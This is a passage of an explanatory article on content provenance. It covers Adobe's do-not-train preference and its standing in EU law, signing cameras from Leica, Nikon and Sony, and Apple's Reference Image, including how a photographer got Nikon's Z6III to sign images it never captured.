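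The preference is worded as a request. It doesn't encrypt the file or disrupt training, and a program that collects pictures from the web can copy a marked drawing as easily as any other. The preference has an effect only if a developer writes software to look for it and then chooses to comply.

### Who honours it

Adobe honors the do-not-train preference. If someone uploads a marked picture to Firefly as a reference for the style or layout of a new image, Firefly rejects it and prompts the user for another. Adobe also bars marked copies from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed pictures, because it trains Firefly on Stock content. Adobe says it trains Firefly only on licensed and public-domain material, so the preference affects what people can upload to Firefly more than what Adobe trains it on.

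In 2024, Spawning, a company that collects opt-outs on behalf of creators, committed to recognising the preference. Spawning runs a "Do Not Train" registry but doesn't build the large image models that creators worry about. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, have agreed to honour the registry, but that agreement doesn't establish that either company reads the preference in a Content Credential.

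In September 2025, Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* named Firefly and Spawning as supporters. The March 2026 help page names only Firefly and says Adobe is working on wider adoption. Adobe gives no reason for dropping Spawning, so it is unclear whether the commitment lapsed.

No other AI developer appears to have committed publicly. In October 2024, Andy Parsons of Adobe said in Tech Brew's *Adobe’s new tool aims to let artists opt out of AI training* that "many other conversations" were in late stages. In April 2025, the photography site DPReview asked OpenAI about the preference, but OpenAI had nothing to share.

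Publishers have hardly used the assertion either. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* found it on the websites of only one publisher out of 502, IPTC itself, which used it on four images. The count leaves out individual artists, the app's main audience, but such low use gives developers little reason to support the assertion.

They also have several competing formats to choose from. An early draft from W3C, the web's main standards body, lists CAWG's assertion alongside others, including Really Simple Licensing and a format from the picture-licensing group PLUS. The draft cites an analysis that calls these vocabularies "divergent, fragmented, and imbalanced".

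### Whether European law gives it force

The preference could matter most in the EU. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for text and data, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for work online. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

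An assertion that marks data mining and AI training as "notAllowed" looks like such a reservation. The EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) interprets the rules generously in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025). According to LexBlog's summary, the office suggests that "expressly" could have a broad meaning, that licensees and representatives might be able to reserve rights as well as the owner, and that a statement in ordinary language may be enough. It also considers existing opt-out methods limited in effect and calls for standard ones.

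But the study deals with opt-outs in general, and no court appears to have ruled on this assertion. A developer could argue that Adobe's wording, "I request", is only a request and doesn't reserve any rights. It could also say that it never saw the preference because a platform had stripped the metadata before the developer collected the picture. The watermark might still lead to the record, but whether a developer has to look for watermarks is unsettled. For now, a European artist would be safer also stating the reservation in plain words on the page where the picture appears.

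### Goodwill, old copies and false signatures

Critics mainly object that the system depends on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to restrain. Adobe largely concedes this. Dezeen's *Adobe Content Authenticity app is designed to empower creators*, a paid promotion for Adobe, says there is no guarantee other developers will comply.

Parsons argues that creators should be able to state their wishes while the law catches up, and that developers can respect those wishes because "opt-outs here and there" probably won't make a model worse. This is a good argument for honouring the preference while few people use it. If most artists ticked the box, developers would lose far more by honouring it, and their goodwill would be least reliable when the most artists depended on it. Blumenthal says creators must press for adoption themselves, and Adobe says it is lobbying policymakers in the EU,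 the UK and elsewhere.

The preference also can't remove a picture from an existing dataset or a trained model. Adobe says that users can't add a credential to a picture already online, so they have to sign and publish a new copy. Blumenthal says the app handles 50 files at a time partly so that people can sign older work quickly. Any unsigned copies stay in circulation without the request.

The third weakness is that people can sign work that isn't theirs. DPReview pointed out in *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024) that users only attest that they own a picture, which the app can't verify. Confirming someone's name through LinkedIn doesn't show that they made the picture.

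When the public beta opened, DPReview returned to the problem in *Adobe's Content Authenticity enters public beta, but with some flaws* (2025). It compared two pictures in Inspect, one that a user had signed in the app and one with credentials from the camera that took it. The camera's record contained more detail, but Inspect gave both pictures about the same prominence. It didn't tell viewers that the user had only uploaded a file and ticked a box. Inspect described the contents as "information shared by people involved in making this content", although the app can't check whether the person signing a picture helped make it. An AI-generated picture with no watermark or credentials of its own would have received the same badge.

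Adobe's defence against false signatures is to attach each one to a LinkedIn-verified name or a social media account, so that the signer can be held accountable. It also gives an address where creators can report that someone else has signed their work. This may deter people with a reputation to lose, but it does little against someone with a throwaway account, and reporting relies on the real artist noticing the false signature.

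DPReview still saw good reasons to use the app, such as adding a name to a photo that already has a camera record, and suggested colour-coding the credentials by origin. This would be easy to do and would let viewers tell a signature that a camera made at the moment of capture from one that somebody added to a finished file.

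## Cameras that sign photos: the Leica M11-P and the Nikon Z6III

Signing a finished picture in the Content Authenticity app can attach a name to it, but the record can't show where the picture came from. A camera can start the record earlier, when it saves the photo and before anyone can edit the file. Michael J. Hußmann of the German magazine Docma, quoted in heise online's *Photo news*, says this is the only chance to make a forgery-resistant record of a picture's creation. Editing software can record a later crop or colour change, but it can't verify the original.

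### What the camera signs

The signature covers the picture and some facts about how the camera made it. When Adobe announced a partnership with Leica and Nikon in 2022, it listed the camera model, manufacturer and image content as covered, and called Leica's signature "forgery-proof".

Anyone who copies a camera's private key can sign other files as if they came from that camera, so manufacturers try to keep the key in hardware that even the owner can't read.

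If the photographer edits the signed photo in Photoshop with Content Credentials turned on, Photoshop adds the edits to the camera's record, and Adobe's Inspect tool shows both. Nikon (2025) goes too far in saying that such a history can prove "that no misleading edits have been made", as the UK government did with similar wording.

### The Leica M11-P

Leica announced the M11-P on 26 October 2023. Leica's *New: Leica M11-P* (2023) calls it the world's first camera to create "a seamless chain of authenticity from capturing to ..." with Content Credentials. The company had photojournalists in mind, especially those working in conflict areas. It had already demonstrated signing in an ordinary M11, which has the same 60-megapixel sensor and processor. *Leica M11-P launches as first camera with content credentials* (Bhardwaj, 2023) gives the launch price as $9,195 or €8,950, so few freelancers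 could have bought one just to prove that their pictures were real.

Leica added a secure chipset for signing. Each camera also receives its own certificate on the production line (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera, Leica’s most versatile full-frame system*). The certificates come from the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing house. D-Trust operates the certificate system behind the M11-P, according to a Bundesdruckerei case study.

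Signing is optional, and the photographer turns it on in the camera's menu. Leica's *SL Family Release Notes* give the steps for its SL cameras, a separate autofocus line. The photographer opens "Camera Information", then "Leica Content Credentials", and sets "Sign Content" to "On". A keyboard appears for entering the copyright holder and the creator. The camera then marks signed pictures with an icon.

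The photographer types in the creator's name, and none of these steps checks it. The signature protects that name from later changes, but the typed name is weaker evidence of who took the picture than the LinkedIn check in Adobe's web app.

Leica was slow to extend Content Credentials to its other cameras. The SL3, introduced in March 2024, lacked them (Jukic, 2024, *Leica’s SL3 Doesn’t Support Content Credentials, Here’s Why*). The SL3-S brought signing to the SL line just over a year after the M11-P. Because Leica relies on extra hardware for signing, it is probably difficult to add the feature to cameras that people already own.

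A secure chip can keep thieves from copying a key, but it can't check whether the picture the camera's software sends it for signing came from the sensor, which is how Nikon's system failed.

### How the Nikon Z6III signed a picture it hadn't taken

In 2021 Nikon became the first camera maker to join both C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative, according to Nikon's *C2PA/Content Credentials solution for select cameras*. Its first public product was firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, released on 27 August 2025, which added signing to a camera already on sale. Owners had to register with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and apply for a certificate to load onto the camera. Nikon called this the Nikon Authenticity Service. It was technically still a beta, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust.

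Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his experiment. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to take a RAW photo (an unprocessed camera file) of a graphic made in Photoshop that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the signing camera and switched on its multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one.

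That mode lets the photographer choose a RAW file from the card as the first exposure. Horshack chose the graphic and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. He had set the camera to keep the brighter parts of each picture, so the black frame added nothing. The camera merged the two, signed the result and saved a JPEG that showed only the graphic. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site accepted it.

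The signature was valid because the camera had made it with a genuine certificate and nobody had changed the file afterwards. But the record presented the picture as a photo taken by this camera, which had photographed only the inside of a lens cap. Horshack, who hadn't broken any cryptography, blamed "soft targets", ordinary camera functions that an attacker can use to get a false picture signed.

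Nikon had announced that the camera would not add provenance data to pictures edited in-camera. Multiple exposure can bring in an old file, much as editing can, but it is a shooting mode, and the camera signed the resulting pictures.

PetaPixel suggested that the camera should either refuse unsigned pictures in multiple exposures or, as Horshack had also proposed, not sign multiple exposures at all. Not signing any multiple exposures is safer, because even two properly signed photos can combine into a scene that never happened, such as a politician in a room they never entered.

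### The flying pug and the revocation

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer install certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing photos unless their owners connected them to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate.

Horshack used the gap to answer an obvious objection to the first experiment, that it had only shown a photo of a screen. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack describes writing a program that converts an ordinary image file into NEF, Nikon's RAW format. The test image, made with Google's Gemini, showed a pug flying a passenger jet. Horshack put the converted image data into a real NEF file from the non-signing camera, then loaded that file into the signing camera as the first exposure. The result was a signed copy of an AI-generated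 image that had never been photographed.

The colours were wrong, giving the pug a purple tint. Horshack blamed a hasty colour conversion, not any protection in the camera, so a patient forger could have produced a more convincing picture.

Later in September, Nikon told all registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on existing photos "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had used the service honestly therefore lost their proof, as did Horshack. But if Nikon had left the certificates valid, pictures signed through the flaw would have continued to pass verification even after it fixed the camera.

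The revocation worked only in tools that checked for it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, C2PA's software kit could check for revoked certificates, but the available tools didn't do so by default. When someone forced the check, Horshack's pictures failed. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the check the default. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect was still accepting one such image months later.

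Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. That is a fair assessment of Nikon's response but not of the launch, because the company released the signing feature to customers without blocking a mode described in the camera's own manual. heise online argued that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative should test one another's firmware for such gaps, even if this delayed new cameras. It also thought that few fake photos had probably circulated, because so few people used the system.

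### No working service in late 2026

Nikon promised to announce the service's return on the Imaging Cloud website. On 25 August 2026, almost exactly a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled. Firmware 2.01 for the Z6III followed in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes including support for more lenses and a fix for overexposed bursts, but none involving the Authenticity Service or multiple exposure.

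Nikon does not appear to have announced a return since. The Z6III was the only compatible model it had listed by October 2025, so no Nikon camera seems to offer working Content Credentials in late 2026.

### Sony's depth check

Sony charges $24.99 a year for a *Camera Authenticity Solution* licence, which lets supported Alpha and Cinema Line cameras sign their images. As of December 2026, it covers still photos but not video.

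Besides signing the file, the camera records depth information, which Sony can use to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. To get the result, the photographer uploads the photo to Sony's Camera Verify service and receives a report with a link to send to clients or post online. The photographer chooses most of what the report reveals and can document edits without handing over the original.

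The free plan includes 30 credits towards these reports in the first month and one credit a month after that. To get 30 credits every month, a photographer pays another $7.99 a month, which brings the total to about $121 a year including the signing licence. This is much cheaper than buying a Leica, but the photographer has to keep paying.

The depth check addresses photos taken of a monitor, which a signature alone can't detect because the camera really did take the picture. The check does not help with a staged scene, which is as three-dimensional as a real one. Sony acknowledges that Camera Verify does not establish whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true".

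### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, a rival to the C2PA approach. It is an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) notes restrictions in China and the EU at launch.

Apple (2026) argues that existing systems sign too late. A sensor's raw output needs a lot of processing before people can view it, and other manufacturers sign only after their software has finished. An attacker can therefore feed false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before it is signed. Horshack's attack was simpler, but it exploited the same delay between capture and signing.

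Apple splits the signing into two stages. First, the sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixels before they leave it. Each sensor generated its own key pair at the factory and never releases the private key. Second, a separate security chip in the phone signs details such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the resulting file a secure digital negative.

If the photographer wants a picture to share, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data on servers without being able to see it. The servers check that the sensor and the phone belong together, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign it with Apple's signature. The photographer also keeps an ordinary version to edit freely, but anything they erase from it remains visible in the reference image.

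Under this design, an old file on a memory card could not pass as a new capture, because it would lack the sensor's signature over its pixels. The timestamps are also stronger. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the shot, so the photo must have been taken between the two. By contrast, Golaszewski and colleagues could replace the timestamp on a C2PA record.

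Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't identify the phone or tell whether two pictures came from it. Apple says this protects photographers in conflict zones. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, it also says that other systems make a photographer or institution vouch for an image with their own credentials. That claim overstates the difference, because under C2PA's current rules products, rather than people, sign images. But a unique certificate in each camera, such as Leica's, could still let an observer link one photographer's pictures to each other.

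Schneier, a security expert, writes that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A reader pointed out that Apple promises the opposite. Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, so it can revoke the images from one compromised phone without exposing their common source or invalidating images from other phones. Devices check a stored list for revocations, an approach that C2PA forbids for its certificates.

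In exchange for this privacy, users depend on Apple, which certifies the sensors, runs the servers, signs the pictures and decides which to revoke. Another of Schneier's readers worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate the journalist's evidence. A third saw no reason why Apple couldn't have used C2PA and made its pictures work with other companies' tools.

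### Gregory's assessment and the photographed screen

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, has argued for such a camera mode for more than a decade. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls Apple's capture method "the most reliable yet seen for ensuring a photo shows reality". He also praises Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity and for planning how to respond if the system fails. Gregory worked on C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch, so he knows both approaches well.

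Apple also runs an AI model over the raw data to check for the physical traits of an Apple sensor, and keeps the model's workings secret so that forgers can't design around it. Gregory accepts the secrecy but notes that Apple's paper does not say whether the analysis includes a check for photos of screens. Specialist apps for human rights work have had such checks for some time. Developers raised the same problem on Hacker News and Reddit, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

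heise online had already answered this objection for C2PA cameras. A credential can also say who took a picture, where and when, so an unknown person's photo of a US president, taken from a monitor in a German village, would convince nobody. The same picture from a well-known agency photographer outside the White House would be far more credible.

That is a reasonable defence for a newsroom that knows its photographers, though it is weaker if someone has falsified the location or typed in another person's name. It hardly helps Apple, because its system leaves out the photographer's identity and doesn't rely on location. An anonymous reference image of a monitor would have a genuine signature and an accurate time, and a viewer would have little else to judge it by. Apple therefore needs a depth check like Sony's more than the makers of cameras that name the photographer do.
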